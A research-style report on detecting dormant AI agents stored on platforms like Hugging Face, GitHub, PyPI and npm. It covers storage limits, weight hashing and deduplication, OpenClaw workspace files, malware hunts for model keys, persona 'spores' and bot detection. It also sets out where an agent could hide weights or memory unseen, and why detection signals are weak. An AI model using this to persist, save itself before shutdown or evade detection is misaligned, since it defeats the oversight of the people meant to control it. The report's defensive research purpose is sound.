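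To find these looser copies, researchers have to compare the models themselves. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), by Horwitz and colleagues, points out that most datasets and methods in this field rely on models the researchers trained. Accuracy measured on such models may not hold on a real hub, where uploaders combine and convert models in ways the researchers did not plan.

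A model's size in storage is a poor guide to where to look. In *ZipLLM*'s sample, the small models together took up about 20 gigabytes, or 0.09% of the space, so a searcher who began with the largest files could cover almost all the data and still miss every small model.

### Missing descriptions, empty repositories and single uploads

Poor documentation is common on both model hubs and code hosts. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) found that almost 30% of models had no tags at all, though Hugging Face has grown so much since then that the share could now be quite different. GitHub's 2025 figures show that about 63% of public repositories had a README, the file that normally explains what a project is, leaving roughly 146 million without one.

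Hub-wide percentages are harder to find for repositories that are empty, lack a model card or were never updated after the first upload, but a searcher can calculate them from public records. The exploit study collected the name, owner and file list of every model repository on Hugging Face without downloading the models. File lists are enough to count empty repositories and missing model cards.

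| What to count | Where to look | What the count cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing model cards | File lists without a README | Whether an existing card is accurate, or more than an empty template |
| Empty repositories | File lists with nothing beyond automatically created files | Whether the owner deleted files earlier, or plans to add some |
| Repositories never updated | Commit histories with no changes after the first upload | Whether the owner abandoned the work or simply finished it |

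Commit histories take longer to collect because a program has to request each repository's history separately, which means about 3 million requests for the models alone. The number of commits can also exceed the number of uploads, because creating a repository can itself produce a commit, and one upload may appear as several commits if the owner adds the files one by one.

A lack of updates is particularly weak evidence of abandonment. A trained model doesn't need regular maintenance the way software does, and many people prefer one that stays the same. Of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2026, 13 dated from 2022. Most models also lose people's attention quickly. Hugging Face's spring report cites research by Choksi and colleagues in which engagement peaked almost immediately after release and lasted about six weeks on average, so it is normal for a model to attract no interest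 two months after its upload.

### Features that ordinary repositories share with agent state

A dormant agent's repository might have several features that seem suspicious on their own, but these features are common on the hubs, so they are much weaker evidence than they seem.

| Feature | How common it is in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Few downloads | 85.6% of Hugging Face models have fewer than 200 |
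| No description | About 37% of public GitHub repositories have no README |
| Little interest after the first weeks | Engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average |
| A converted copy from an unofficial account | All but 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models |
| Signs that an AI agent wrote the code | Agents started over 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026 |

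The last row covers proposed changes to code, so it doesn't mean that agents created 40% of repositories. Still, agent-written code is now common. Settings files for AI agents are also a poor sign that a repository is dormant. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) reports that new repositories with these files averaged eight times as many commits as those without.

Filtering for low downloads barely narrows the search. Even if every repository with agent state had fewer than 200 downloads, keeping only the models below that threshold would remove just 14.4% of them and leave about 2.5 million. The chance that any one of the remaining models contained agent state would rise by a factor of about 1.17 (1/0.856).

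If every repository with agent state lacked a README, filtering for repositories without one would do slightly better, with a factor of about 2.7 by the same calculation. That assumption is doubtful, because an agent's scaffold may be a copy of a public project that comes with its own README. The filter could then discard the repository the searcher wanted, and it would still leave 146 million others.

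Inactivity and unofficial authorship both fail as signs of agent state because they are typical of how most people use these platforms. A student uploads coursework and never returns, or a volunteer converts a popular model and moves on to the next. An investigator who treated these features as suspicious would mostly be investigating students and volunteers. Combining the features helps less than it might seem, because they tend to occur together in neglected repositories.

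Exact duplication is more useful because it lets a searcher rule files out. A weight file identical to the one the original developer published cannot contain an agent's privately altered weights. But the agent's prompts and memory could still be in a small text file beside it.

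## How large stored weights are, and what free accounts allow

The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes in the form developers usually publish, and about 4 gigabytes after heavy quantisation. Either file would look ordinary on Hugging Face. PyPI would normally reject both, because its usual limit is 100 megabytes per file. Someone who knows the size of the state they are looking for can therefore rule out some platforms and predict how many files it would have to be split into on others.

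### The size of a weight file

A weight file is mostly a long list of numbers, so its size depends on how many numbers there are and how many bits each one takes:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB |
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB |

Real quantised files are usually a little larger than this, because they also contain scaling factors and often keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025) describes a repository with 29 quantised versions of a 9-billion-parameter model, 191 gigabytes in total. The average version is 6.6 gigabytes, or just under 6 bits per parameter.

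Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they produce, but their files still have to contain every parameter. The name Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, means that the model has 122 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at a time.

The formula can also estimate the number of parameters from the file size, but the answer depends on how many bits each parameter takes. A 35-gigabyte file could hold 70 billion parameters at 4 bits, 35 billion at 8 bits or 17.5 billion at 16 bits. The model's configuration file, if there is one, usually shows which is correct.

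### The size of an adapter

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices, which LoRA leaves unchanged. For each matrix it adapts, LoRA stores two thin matrices whose product is a correction to the original. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and a higher rank allows a more detailed correction.

parameters per adapted matrix = rank × (input width + output width)

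A rank-16 adapter on four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each layer of a 32-layer model takes up about 34 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Each matrix needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 extra parameters, and the adapter covers 4 × 32 = 128 matrices, for a total of about 16.8 million parameters.

One original 4,096-by-4,096 matrix also has 16.8 million parameters, so the adapter that corrects 128 of these matrices is only as large as one of them. A model with these dimensions typically has 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the adapter is about 0.2% of its size. Doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size.

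### Limits for free accounts

GitHub's rules depend on how a file is stored, and they are strictest for ordinary files in a repository. GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* describes an add-on (LFS) that keeps large files elsewhere and leaves a small pointer file in the repository. *About releases* gives the rules for finished files attached to a version. GitHub also runs a registry for container images, which are made up of layers, each an archive of files. *Working with the Container registry* gives the size limit for a layer.

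The table combines these rules with Hugging Face's *Storage limits*, PyPI's *Storage Limits* and npm's terms of use. GitHub often counts in mebibytes (MiB) and gibibytes (GiB), which are 5% and 7% larger than megabytes and gigabytes.

| Where | Largest file | Per repository or project | Free public storage | Free private storage | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face repositories | 500 GB | No limit | "Best-effort", no figure | 100 GB per account | June 2026 |
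| GitHub, ordinary files | 100 MiB | Under 5 GB strongly recommended | No account total given | No account total given | August 2026 |
| GitHub LFS | 2 GB | No figure given | 10 GiB per account, shared with private | 10 GiB per account, shared with public | June–July 2026 |
| GitHub releases | Just under 2 GiB | 1,000 files per release, no limit on total size | No account total given | No account total given | August 2026 |
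| GitHub's Container registry | 10 GB per layer | No figure given | Free | Free for now | June–August 2026 |
| PyPI | 100 MB | 10 GB | No account total given | Not offered | June 2026 |
| npm | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given | Paid plans only | March 2022 |

Hugging Face has become less generous with free storage. In a December post on the company's site, julien-c (2024) wrote that public storage was free and, "unless blatant abuse", unlimited. By June 2026, Hugging Face was asking users to be responsible "beyond the first few gigabytes" and to buy a paid plan if they needed substantial space. It also asks that large uploads be useful to the community, which it measures by likes and downloads. A dormant agent's weights would get few of either, but the company could not delete every unpopular model without deleting most of what it hosts.

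GitHub's limits on repository size are also closer to advice than to a cut-off. If a repository strains its systems too much, GitHub may email the owner to ask for changes. The edition of GitHub's *Repository limits* for companies that run GitHub on their own servers recommends a maximum of 10 gigabytes.

npm's terms forbid using the registry as a general-purpose database but give no maximum size. *npm publishで大きいファイルを扱う* reports that the registry rejected a dictionary file as too large, so some limit does exist. The dictionary was put in a GitHub release instead, and the package downloaded it during installation. A searcher who checked only the package's size would have missed the large file.

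### What fits where

The next table compares the calculated sizes with the limits for a free account. Each file count is the minimum number of pieces needed to stay under the platform's limit for a single file.

| What an agent might store | Size | Hugging Face | GitHub | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and memory | 50 KB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The adapter above | 34 MB | Fits | Fits as one ordinary file | Fits as one file |
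| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | Fits, public or private | 2 release files | 40 files |
| 8 billion parameters, 16 bits | 16 GB | Fits in private storage; public has no set limit | 8 release files | Needs an exception |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | Fits in private storage; public has no set limit | 17 release files | Needs an exception |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | Too large for private storage; public at the company's discretion | 233 release files | Needs an exception |

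The size of a small adapter would not attract attention on any of these platforms. At rank 16, the adapter is below the 50 MiB at which GitHub starts to warn the uploader. At rank 32 it would trigger the warning, and at rank 64 GitHub would not accept it as an ordinary file.

For whole models, the normal size varies widely between platforms. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* gives about 1 gigabyte as the size of a typical weight file and says that GGUF files can exceed 8 gigabytes. PyPI is much smaller than Hugging Face. According to a forum post in *Removing quota limits on PyPI*, the entire registry held about 24 terabytes at the time, so a single trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would have added 2%.

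GitHub LFS can store the 4-gigabyte model, but its free download allowance is too small for frequent use. According to GitHub's *Git Large File Storage billing*, an account gets 10 GiB of free downloads a month, enough to download that model twice. If a third download exceeds the allowance and the account has no payment method, GitHub turns off LFS for that account until the next month. Downloads by strangers count toward the allowance, so they could cause an agent's scheduled restart to fail.

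A search of every public repository on GitHub could miss public container images, because GitHub does not link an image to a repository when someone uploads it from the command line. Newly published images are also private by default. The registry stops any upload after 10 minutes, so a full 10-gigabyte layer has to upload at an average of at least about 17 megabytes per second. GitHub currently charges nothing to store container images and promises at least a month's notice before that changes.

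### The records that large uploads leave

Hugging Face and GitHub LFS both replace a large file in the repository with a small pointer file, which lists the original's exact size and its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the contents. An outsider can therefore check the size and hash of a 35-gigabyte file in a public repository without downloading it. Hugging Face also explains how to search a repository's history for a hash to find every commit that added or replaced the file.

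Hugging Face lets owners compress a repository's whole history into one commit, which permanently removes the record of earlier large files. A repository with a single commit may therefore have changed many times or never. Buckets keep no such history, and their owners can change the contents, according to Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets*.

GitHub keeps release files outside the commit history, but it shows when each file was created, and its API gives each file's download count. A searcher who saves these counts regularly would notice a new download of a file that no one had fetched for a year.

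To get more space on PyPI, a project's owner files an issue that links to the project, gives its size and describes its purpose, and a person then decides. PyPI lists large pre-trained machine-learning models among its usual reasons for refusal, along with projects with no connection to an established project or organisation. An agent asking for room for its weights would probably be refused for both reasons, and its request would remain on a public issue tracker.

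Quotas apply to accounts, however, and the agents in the July attack mostly used other people's accounts. A stolen token for a paid Hugging Face organisation could give an agent many terabytes of storage. On GitHub, a file uploaded through LFS counts against the repository owner's quota, whoever uploads it. GitHub can email the owner when usage reaches 90% and 100% of the free allowance. A company that pays for more storage may first notice someone else's files through an unexplained rise in usage.

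### Bulk storage on npm

Endor Labs' *How fake font packages abused npm as a CDN* reports that four accounts published 101 packages on npm, which has no firm quota, starting on 12 December 2025. Most of the packages had thousands of versions. Together they held about 34 TiB, enough for some 75 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. The files were labelled as fonts but were probably encrypted video.

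The uploads left plenty of traces. From around Christmas, all four accounts added almost identical amounts of data each day. The supposed fonts also had a declared length of 1.5 gigabytes, although none was larger than 12 megabytes. A mirror of npm blocked two of the accounts after one day. All four disappeared from npm itself on 23 January, six weeks after the first upload.

That is a slow response to an enormous upload, and a dormant agent would need far less space. A 35-gigabyte model would be about a thousandth of the total, and it would not attract the millions of gigabytes of downloads that these packages did in one month. The case is good evidence that npm could hold a large model in pieces, at least then. Since July 2026 npm has scanned new packages before releasing them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says the delay is usually about five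 minutes but can be longer because of a package's content or size. Whether such a scan would flag stored weights is uncertain, since the packages in this case contained almost no code and nothing malicious.

### How Hugging Face recognises copies

Hugging Face's practice of storing repeated data only once, known as deduplication, is also a good way to recognise known weights.

When someone uploads a large file, a program on their computer cuts it into chunks of about 64 kilobytes. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* explains that the program runs a short calculation over a sliding window of bytes and cuts wherever the result matches a set pattern. Because the cutting points depend on the file's contents, inserting a few bytes in the middle changes only the chunk around the insertion. If the chunks had a fixed length, the insertion would shift every later chunk, and none would match the old version.

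The program then calculates a fingerprint for each chunk and uploads only the chunks it cannot match to stored ones. Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm* requires chunking to be deterministic, so two unrelated users who upload the same data get the same chunks.

A 16-gigabyte model has about 250,000 chunks, and asking the server about each one would be slow. According to Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, the program may ask only about the first chunk of a file and roughly one in every 1,024 of the others, or about 240 chunks for this model. If one matches, the server returns a list of chunks stored near it, so the program can recognise those without asking about them.

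An unmodified copy of a known model takes up almost no new space on Hugging Face. Users can copy a model within the hub without uploading it again, because Hugging Face copies only the fingerprints. GitHub LFS uses much more storage for altered files. If someone changes one byte of a 500-megabyte file, GitHub counts another 500 megabytes against the account.

Outsiders can recognise an exact copy by comparing the SHA-256 hash in its pointer file with the hash of the developer's original. This also works between Hugging Face and GitHub LFS, provided nobody has split or repacked the file. But changing even one byte changes the hash, so a file with one line of the model's description edited has a new hash, even though nearly all of its 250,000 chunks are the same. Hugging Face's staff could still find the match from the chunks the system already stores. An outsider would have to download both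 files and split them into chunks with Hugging Face's published code.

A failure to match is weaker evidence than a match, because Hugging Face uses deduplication to speed up transfers and accepts that it will miss some repeated data. The program may skip short, isolated matches because a file scattered across many storage blocks is slow to read. The system also helps little in tracing an unknown uploader from outside. Hugging Face scrambles the fingerprints in its replies, so people can confirm only chunks they already have, and a match identifies a storage block that many repositories may share.

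Altered weights are harder to recognise. A 64-kilobyte chunk holds about 32,000 parameters at 16 bits, and it matches only if all of them are unchanged. Retraining an entire model usually changes nearly every parameter slightly, so few chunks will match. Retraining only some layers leaves the others recognisable. Methods that compare parameter values can sometimes link a fully retrained copy to its source.

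Quantised versions of a model can share a lot of data. The 29 versions of the 9-billion-parameter model took up 97 gigabytes instead of 191 when Hugging Face uploaded them to a test system. The saving came from overlap within that one repository, so it doesn't show that the system could match a quantised model to the original.

### When storage limits matter to an agent

An agent built on an openly published model can download its weights again instead of storing them. Storage limits therefore matter mainly for agents that depend on unpublished weights, either stolen from a company or made by privately altering an open model. Even then, the 100 gigabytes of free private storage on Hugging Face can hold a model of about 200 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or 50 billion at 16 bits. An altered 8-billion-parameter model would take up a small part of that, and no outside search could find it.

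Quotas matter mainly for the largest models. A stolen trillion-parameter model would take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 2 terabytes at 16 bits, far more than a free account can store privately. Whoever stored it on Hugging Face would have to make it public, pay for storage, use someone else's paid account or split it across several accounts. Outsiders could see a public upload, and Hugging Face would have records of all four.

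An agent might still keep its own copy of an open model in case the developer withdrew the original. Defenders can prepare by saving the SHA-256 hashes of widely used models while the originals are online. An exact copy would have the same hashes even after the original was gone.

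## Agents stored as code, prompts and memory, without weights

The state of an agent without weights is a folder of text and small programs, plus a few settings that name a model and give access to it. Upload limits and weight fingerprints don't help find such a folder, so a searcher has to read the text and judge its purpose.

### What the folder contains

OpenClaw is a convenient example because many people use it and its layout is public. It keeps an agent's character and memory in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the folder's standard contents.

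| File or folder | Contents | When the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and limits | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the owner |
| memory/ | One dated log per day | Usually today's and yesterday's logs |
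| skills/ | Instructions and scripts for particular jobs | When a job calls for them |
| BOOT.md | A startup checklist | When the main program starts, if the owner has turned this on |

Most of these files are plain-language instructions and notes, but skills can include scripts. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that these scripts run directly on the computer without the model inspecting them. An investigator should read the scripts first, because they can do things the model might have refused to do.

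OpenClaw's documentation gives size limits but not typical sizes. Its editor accepts files of up to 2 MiB, far more than most notes need. The earlier estimate of 50 kilobytes for a whole agent is about 8,000 words of English. Daily logs would add about 730 kilobytes a year if the agent wrote 2 kilobytes a day.

OpenClaw stores model settings, credentials and conversation records outside the workspace, and tells users to keep them out of the workspace's repository. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked out where an early 2026 version stored its data by installing it on a virtual machine and comparing copies of the disk made before and after each action. The agent's scheduled tasks were in one file and its model keys in another. Gruber and Hilgert consider the session transcripts the richest evidence, because these include the model's reasoning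 and the tools it used. OpenClaw has since moved keys and transcripts into a database, which an ordinary text search of a repository would probably miss.

OpenClaw recommends backing up the workspace to a private Git repository. A user who does this for ordinary reasons and then switches off the computer has stored most of a dormant agent.

### What happens on restart

To move an agent to a new machine, the user downloads the repository, points OpenClaw's settings at the folder and starts the gateway, the program that runs continuously and passes messages to the agent. The new machine also needs a key for the model, because the recommended backup leaves keys out.

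The model remembers nothing between sessions by itself. *ZoneClaw* (2026) uses a short formula to describe how the stored files make up for this:

C₀ = W ∥ u

The model's starting text, C₀, is the text of the workspace files (W) followed by the user's instruction (u). The symbol ∥ means the two are joined. Anything the agent needs to remember after a dormant period must be in W or in a file it can look up later.

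Scheduled prompts can also put the agent to work without a new message from a person. Bau Lab describes a "heartbeat" prompt that wakes the agent about every 30 minutes, and "cron" prompts that run at set times. The gateway must already be running, because these prompts cannot start it. Gruber and Hilgert found the schedule outside the workspace, so a standard backup of that version would not restore it.

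Some security tests approximate a very short dormancy. In several tasks from *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), the tester plants text in one session and restarts the gateway, which clears the conversation but leaves the files on disk. The tester then makes a harmless request to see whether the planted text still affects the agent. These tasks measure attacks on an agent's memory, and the agent is off only briefly, so they are weak evidence about restarting an agent after several months.

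A restarted agent may also behave differently from the original. Gruber and Hilgert warn that identical inputs can leave different traces, because the model, the software environment and the conversation so far all affect what the agent does. An agent restarted with a different model could differ even more.

### Where a defender can stop a restart

| What the agent needs | How a defender can remove it | Why that may not be enough |
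|---|---|---|
| The stored files | The platform takes down the repository | Other copies may exist |
| A model | The provider closes the account or retires the model | Anyone who has downloaded an open model no longer needs a provider |
| Credentials and a way to pay | The owner or provider cancels the key | Whoever restarts the agent may supply a new one |
| A host | The hosting company closes the account, or the owner wipes the machine | An agent that uses a remote model can run on a cheap server |
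| A trigger | An administrator deletes the scheduled job | A person can start the agent by hand |

An agent needs all five at once, so a defender can stop it by removing any one of them. Cancelling a key is often the most practical step because it disables every copy of the agent that depends on that key, including copies the defender has not found.

A model provider's power to disable an agent depends on where the agent gets its model. Fishbein, in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, lists five families of malware that call a language model while they run. They are not dormant agents, but they depend on a model in the same way. MalTerminal and PROMPTFLUX each carry an API key in their code, so OpenAI or Google could disable them by cancelling the key. LameHug uses a model hosted by Hugging Face. PromptLock, a research prototype from New York University, uses a model running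 on the infected computer, so no model company can cut it off. QUIETVAULT uses whatever AI tool its victim has already installed.

An agent's dependencies can also fail while it is dormant for a long time, even if no defender acts. MalTerminal contains the address of an OpenAI service that OpenAI deprecated in November 2023. OpenClaw's current repair tool no longer handles one workspace file from before July 2026, so owners with that old layout have to upgrade to version 2026.9.7 first. Plain-text notes last better because any later model can read them.

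### How analysts hunt for programs that call models

A program that calls a commercial model usually contains an API key and some prompts. In 2025, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for both on VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files for malware.

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe the two methods in *LABScon25 Replay*. To find keys, they wrote YARA rules, which search files for specified patterns, to match the formats that different providers use. To find prompts, they searched programs for text structured like a prompt, then used a small language model to judge whether its purpose was malicious. Their year-long search matched more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

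*Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) reports that most of the matches were harmless leaks, where developers had left keys in ordinary software. Cyber Security News reports that the team narrowed the results by focusing on files with several keys, which malware might carry as spares, and on malicious prompts.

This led them to MalTerminal, a Windows program that asks GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code for controlling a computer remotely. Its outdated OpenAI address suggests it was written before November 2023, which would probably make it the earliest known malware of its kind. But The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it against a real target, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for testing defences. The prompt search also found a people-search agent, an assistant for security testing and a program that operates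 a phone by reading its screen, some of which could have legitimate uses.

Later hunts used different patterns and collections. Fishbein and Eran Segal searched VirusTotal for keys from a longer list of providers. The security company Arctic Wolf searched several malware collections for signs that AI had written a program or that the program called a model. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) took files with any connection to AI, even just a borrowed brand name, and checked how many had reached Unit 42's customers.

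| Hunt | Files | What the files turned out to be |
|---|---|---|
| Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro | Over 7,000 | Mostly ordinary software with leaked keys |
| Fishbein | 659 | At least 65% Android apps. About 99.5% of the 647 keys no longer worked |
| Arctic Wolf | 22,331 | About 8% had code for calling a model while running, and about 7% contained keys |
| Unit 42 | 405 | 12 had appeared on customers' computers |

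The three keys that still worked in Fishbein's search all came from Android apps whose developers had exposed them by mistake. Fishbein suspects that model providers scan VirusTotal and cancel the keys they find, but many of the files were old, so the owners may have replaced the keys themselves. The search also matched three copies of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, that happened to contain AI keys. Finding a key in a file is therefore weak evidence that the program is an agent, and even weaker evidence that anyone could restart it.

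Arctic Wolf counted tutorial-style comments, numbered steps and emoji among its signs of AI authorship. Agents now write much of the new code on code hosts, so the same signs would match a lot of ordinary work there.

Unit 42's result is useful mainly as a warning that collected samples may not reflect what reaches real machines. About 97% of its files never appeared on a customer's machine, and many were research code or security tests. Unit 42 describes the other 12 files, about 3%, as malware that AI helped to write or deliver, or that used AI as a lure. It does not describe any of them as calling a model while running. The customer data ended in June 2025, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to what has spread since.

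A program that appears to contact a model may not be doing so. Akamai analysts investigated a file they expected to be using a model to generate code, but it only imitated a model service's address.

None of these hunts targeted dormant agents on a code host or model hub. People send programs to VirusTotal to have them checked, and few would send a folder of notes. Key searches, including the platforms' own scans for leaked keys, would also miss a workspace whose owner had followed OpenClaw's advice. Searching for prompts is more promising because an agent without weights has to store its instructions somewhere. But prompts are also common in legitimate projects on code hosts, so the searcher would still have to judge their purpose.

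### Persona text that people post in public

Some people post text intended to re-create a particular chatbot personality, and others paste it into the chatbots they use. The person pasting the text starts the process, and the chatbot company supplies the computing power.

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes examining hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. Lopez uses the term "seeds" for short prompts meant to bring out a general type of persona, often one preoccupied with spirals and its own self-awareness. "Spores" are collections of information about one specific persona, meant to let it continue or reappear later. Users also shared guides to making spores, detailed enough for people without technical skills.

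Most spores were for their owner's use, though some people spread theirs widely. Lopez found almost nothing that fitted the pattern before January 2025, then a sharp rise in early April and a decline in August. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona.

The examples in the post are good evidence that people posted such text and that some meant it to preserve a persona. It is much less clear how common the practice was. Lopez gives no count of cases, has no comparison group, and judged by impression whether a seed had worked. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that personas began a project, such as spreading seeds, in about 30% of cases. But its description closely follows Lopez's wording in places, so it may not be independent evidence.

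Lopez also argues that the persona, rather than the underlying model, is the agent, and that many personas act as parasites by feeding users' false beliefs and getting them to spread the text. Lopez thinks this most likely arose without a deliberate plan, but says that what exactly was going on "is still not clear".

One commenter objected that the post studies the texts closely but hardly considers what the people believed. If a user thinks a persona is a sentient being in trouble, posting its text is misguided altruism. The commenter compared the post to an account of Christianity as a text that infects its hosts, with no mention of what Christians believe. The commenter also pointed out that the case for calling the personas parasites relies on users' delusions, which the post barely describes.

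Lopez replied that describing individual delusions could have drawn hostile attention to the people involved, and that a persona could be parasitic even if its user had good motives. Another commenter defended studying how the texts spread as a separate question from whether their claims are true. The follow-up post *Persona Parasitology* notes that the parasite language has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what predictions would follow from it.

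People's reasons for copying a text affect how far it spreads, so the objection about beliefs is a good one, but a searcher does not need to settle whether the personas are parasites. A spore can preserve a personality and some memory, but as Lopez describes it, it doesn't include tools, a working key or a schedule. It is much less complete than an OpenClaw backup, and a person has to supply those missing parts.

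Withdrawing the model seems to be only a partial remedy. Lopez attributes the August decline mainly to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August, but OpenAI restored it within days, so the retirement may not fully explain the decline. Users had also moved personas to other companies' models.

### Telling a dormant agent from an ordinary project

A searcher often cannot distinguish a dormant agent's folder from legitimate agent projects on a public platform by looking at the files alone. For example, OpenSkyNet's *Agent Runtime* is part of a public Hugging Face repository that holds a snapshot of an OpenClaw-based project's workspace. A search for stored agents should find it, but publishing such a snapshot is not suspicious.

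Most of OpenClaw's roughly 51,000 forks are probably copies of the framework, with blank templates where a working agent would have its own notes. A workspace with months of dated logs evidently belonged to an agent in use. The table lists dated logs and other features that may distinguish working agents from copies of a framework, with the evidence for each.

| Feature | What it might separate | What the evidence shows |
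|---|---|---|
| Standard file names | OpenClaw workspaces from other projects | The names are in the public source code. The hunts above did not test them |
| Dated logs and a filled-in memory file | Agents in use from blank copies of the framework | No measurement in the hunts above |
| An embedded key | Programs that call a model from other software | Measured on VirusTotal, where most matches were developers' mistakes |
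| Several keys in one file | Malware with spare keys from ordinary leaks | SentinelLABS used it to narrow its search, but it also matches harmless files |
| Prompts with a malicious purpose | Offensive tools from ordinary agents | It led to MalTerminal, but also to security-testing tools |
| Alchemical symbols | Lopez's personas from other chatbot text | Lopez calls the symbols "a good tell", without an error rate |
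| Settings, schedule and keys stored together | A store that could run unattended from a normal backup | No measurement in the hunts above |

File names are the easiest feature to search for, but they go out of date. *Workspace Structure* shows that OpenClaw's source code sets the standard file names, including TOOLS.md and HEARTBEAT.md. One version of OpenClaw's backup instructions includes both files, but the version in *Agent workspace* mentions neither. A searcher would need the names from every version, and would still miss agents built with other frameworks.

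A pirated Italian dictionary app in Fishbein's results is a clear counterexample to the multiple-key rule. It contained 37 keys from three providers, so a searcher who ranked files by number of keys would have put it near the top.

The completeness of a folder looks more promising as a warning sign. OpenClaw advises users to leave settings and credentials out of the repository, so a folder that combines them with the agent's memory and a schedule goes against that advice. Careless users also do this by mistake, so somebody would have to count how often it happens before treating the combination as a warning sign. They could take a random sample of public agent repositories, ask the owners what each is for, and record which features it has.

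Even a good count would not distinguish a person backing up an agent from an agent saving itself before a shutdown, because both could upload exactly the same files. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know who controlled the account and whether anyone had authorised the upload.

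## Reading account and commit activity for signs of automated management

To find out who controls a folder of agent files, an investigator has to look at the account that uploaded it. A program can run such an account for months without a person, creating repositories, uploading files and writing commit messages, and the account's records often make this obvious. Signs of automation used to be a useful warning, but so many developers now work through AI agents that the investigator also has to check whether anyone is responsible for the account.

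### Which records are public

| Record | What an outsider can read | What only the platform holds |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | The joining date, on GitHub | The registered email address, login history and payment details |
| Commit times | The date stored in each commit | A full log of when uploads arrived |
| Commit messages | The whole text, including any authorship trailer (a line at the end that names a co-author) | Which login or token sent the commit |
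| Token use | Nothing directly | Which token acted, when, and from which network address |
| File names | All names in public repositories, usually including earlier versions | Names in private repositories |
| Links between accounts | Similar names, shared files, and code that mentions another account | Shared network addresses and contact details |

Uploaders choose some of what appears in the public records. On a code host, the date and author name in a commit come from the uploader's computer, and either can be wrong.

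GitHub also publishes recent account activity through its Events API, which returns at most an account's last 300 public events and nothing older than 90 days, according to Chidambaram, Decan and Mens in *A Bot Identification Model and Tool Based on GitHub Activity Sequences*. If someone uploaded an agent's files and then left the account alone, the event list would be empty after three months. The commits would still be in the repository, but a searcher who also wanted the events would have to save them before then.

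### How bot detectors turn activity into a score

The first detectors targeted simple bots that repeat one job, such as updating a project's dependencies. The easiest method is to look for "bot" in the account name. *Do Bots Modify the Workflow of GitHub Teams?* (2021) checked 612 such accounts by hand and confirmed about 70% as bots. Some of the rest were false matches. The method also flags people called Abbott or Cabot.

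Repeated commit messages are another clue. *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (2020) describes a bot that used the message "update html" for all 739 of its commits. The paper's detection method mostly failed on bots that add a few words to a message a person wrote.

*A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots* (Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues, 2020) presents BoDeGHa, a tool that applies the same idea to comments. BoDeGHa groups an account's similar comments into patterns, because a bot that repeats itself produces many comments but few patterns. Its reported F1 score was 0.98. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, with recall, the share of bots that the tool flags.

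RABBIT looks at what an account does instead of what it writes. The first version, which Chidambaram, Mens and Decan (2024), in *RABBIT*, described, used six features and scored 0.92. The later version works as follows:

1. RABBIT asks GitHub for the account type. GitHub labels the accounts of registered apps as bots, so those need no further analysis.
2. For an ordinary user account, it fetches the recent events. If there are fewer than five, it returns "unknown".
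3. It sorts the events into 24 kinds of activity and calculates 38 features. The typical bot in the researchers' data performed 4 kinds of activity in one owner's repositories, and the typical human performed 10 kinds across four owners' repositories.
4. A classifier combines many small decision trees into a probability, p, that the account is a bot.
5. RABBIT reports a verdict with a confidence score of 2 × |p − 0.5|. A probability of 0.9 gives "bot" with confidence 0.8, and a probability of 0.5 gives a confidence of zero.

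Chidambaram and colleagues compared several tools on the same 860 accounts, about half of them bots. Precision and recall in the table are averages over bots and humans.

| Method | What it reads | Precision | Recall | Accounts without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bot" in the name | Account name | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0 |
| BoDeGHa | Comments | 0.89 | 0.49 | 392 |
| BoDeGiC | Commit messages | 0.79 | 0.22 | 627 |
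| BotHunter | Profile, name, activity and text | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| RABBIT's model | Activity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

BoDeGHa did much worse here than in its own test because it needs at least 10 comments from an account, and many accounts had fewer. BotHunter performed best, but it relies heavily on names. Without its name check, it found 59% of bots instead of 93%. The 59% figure is a better guide to how well it would detect an agent with an ordinary username.

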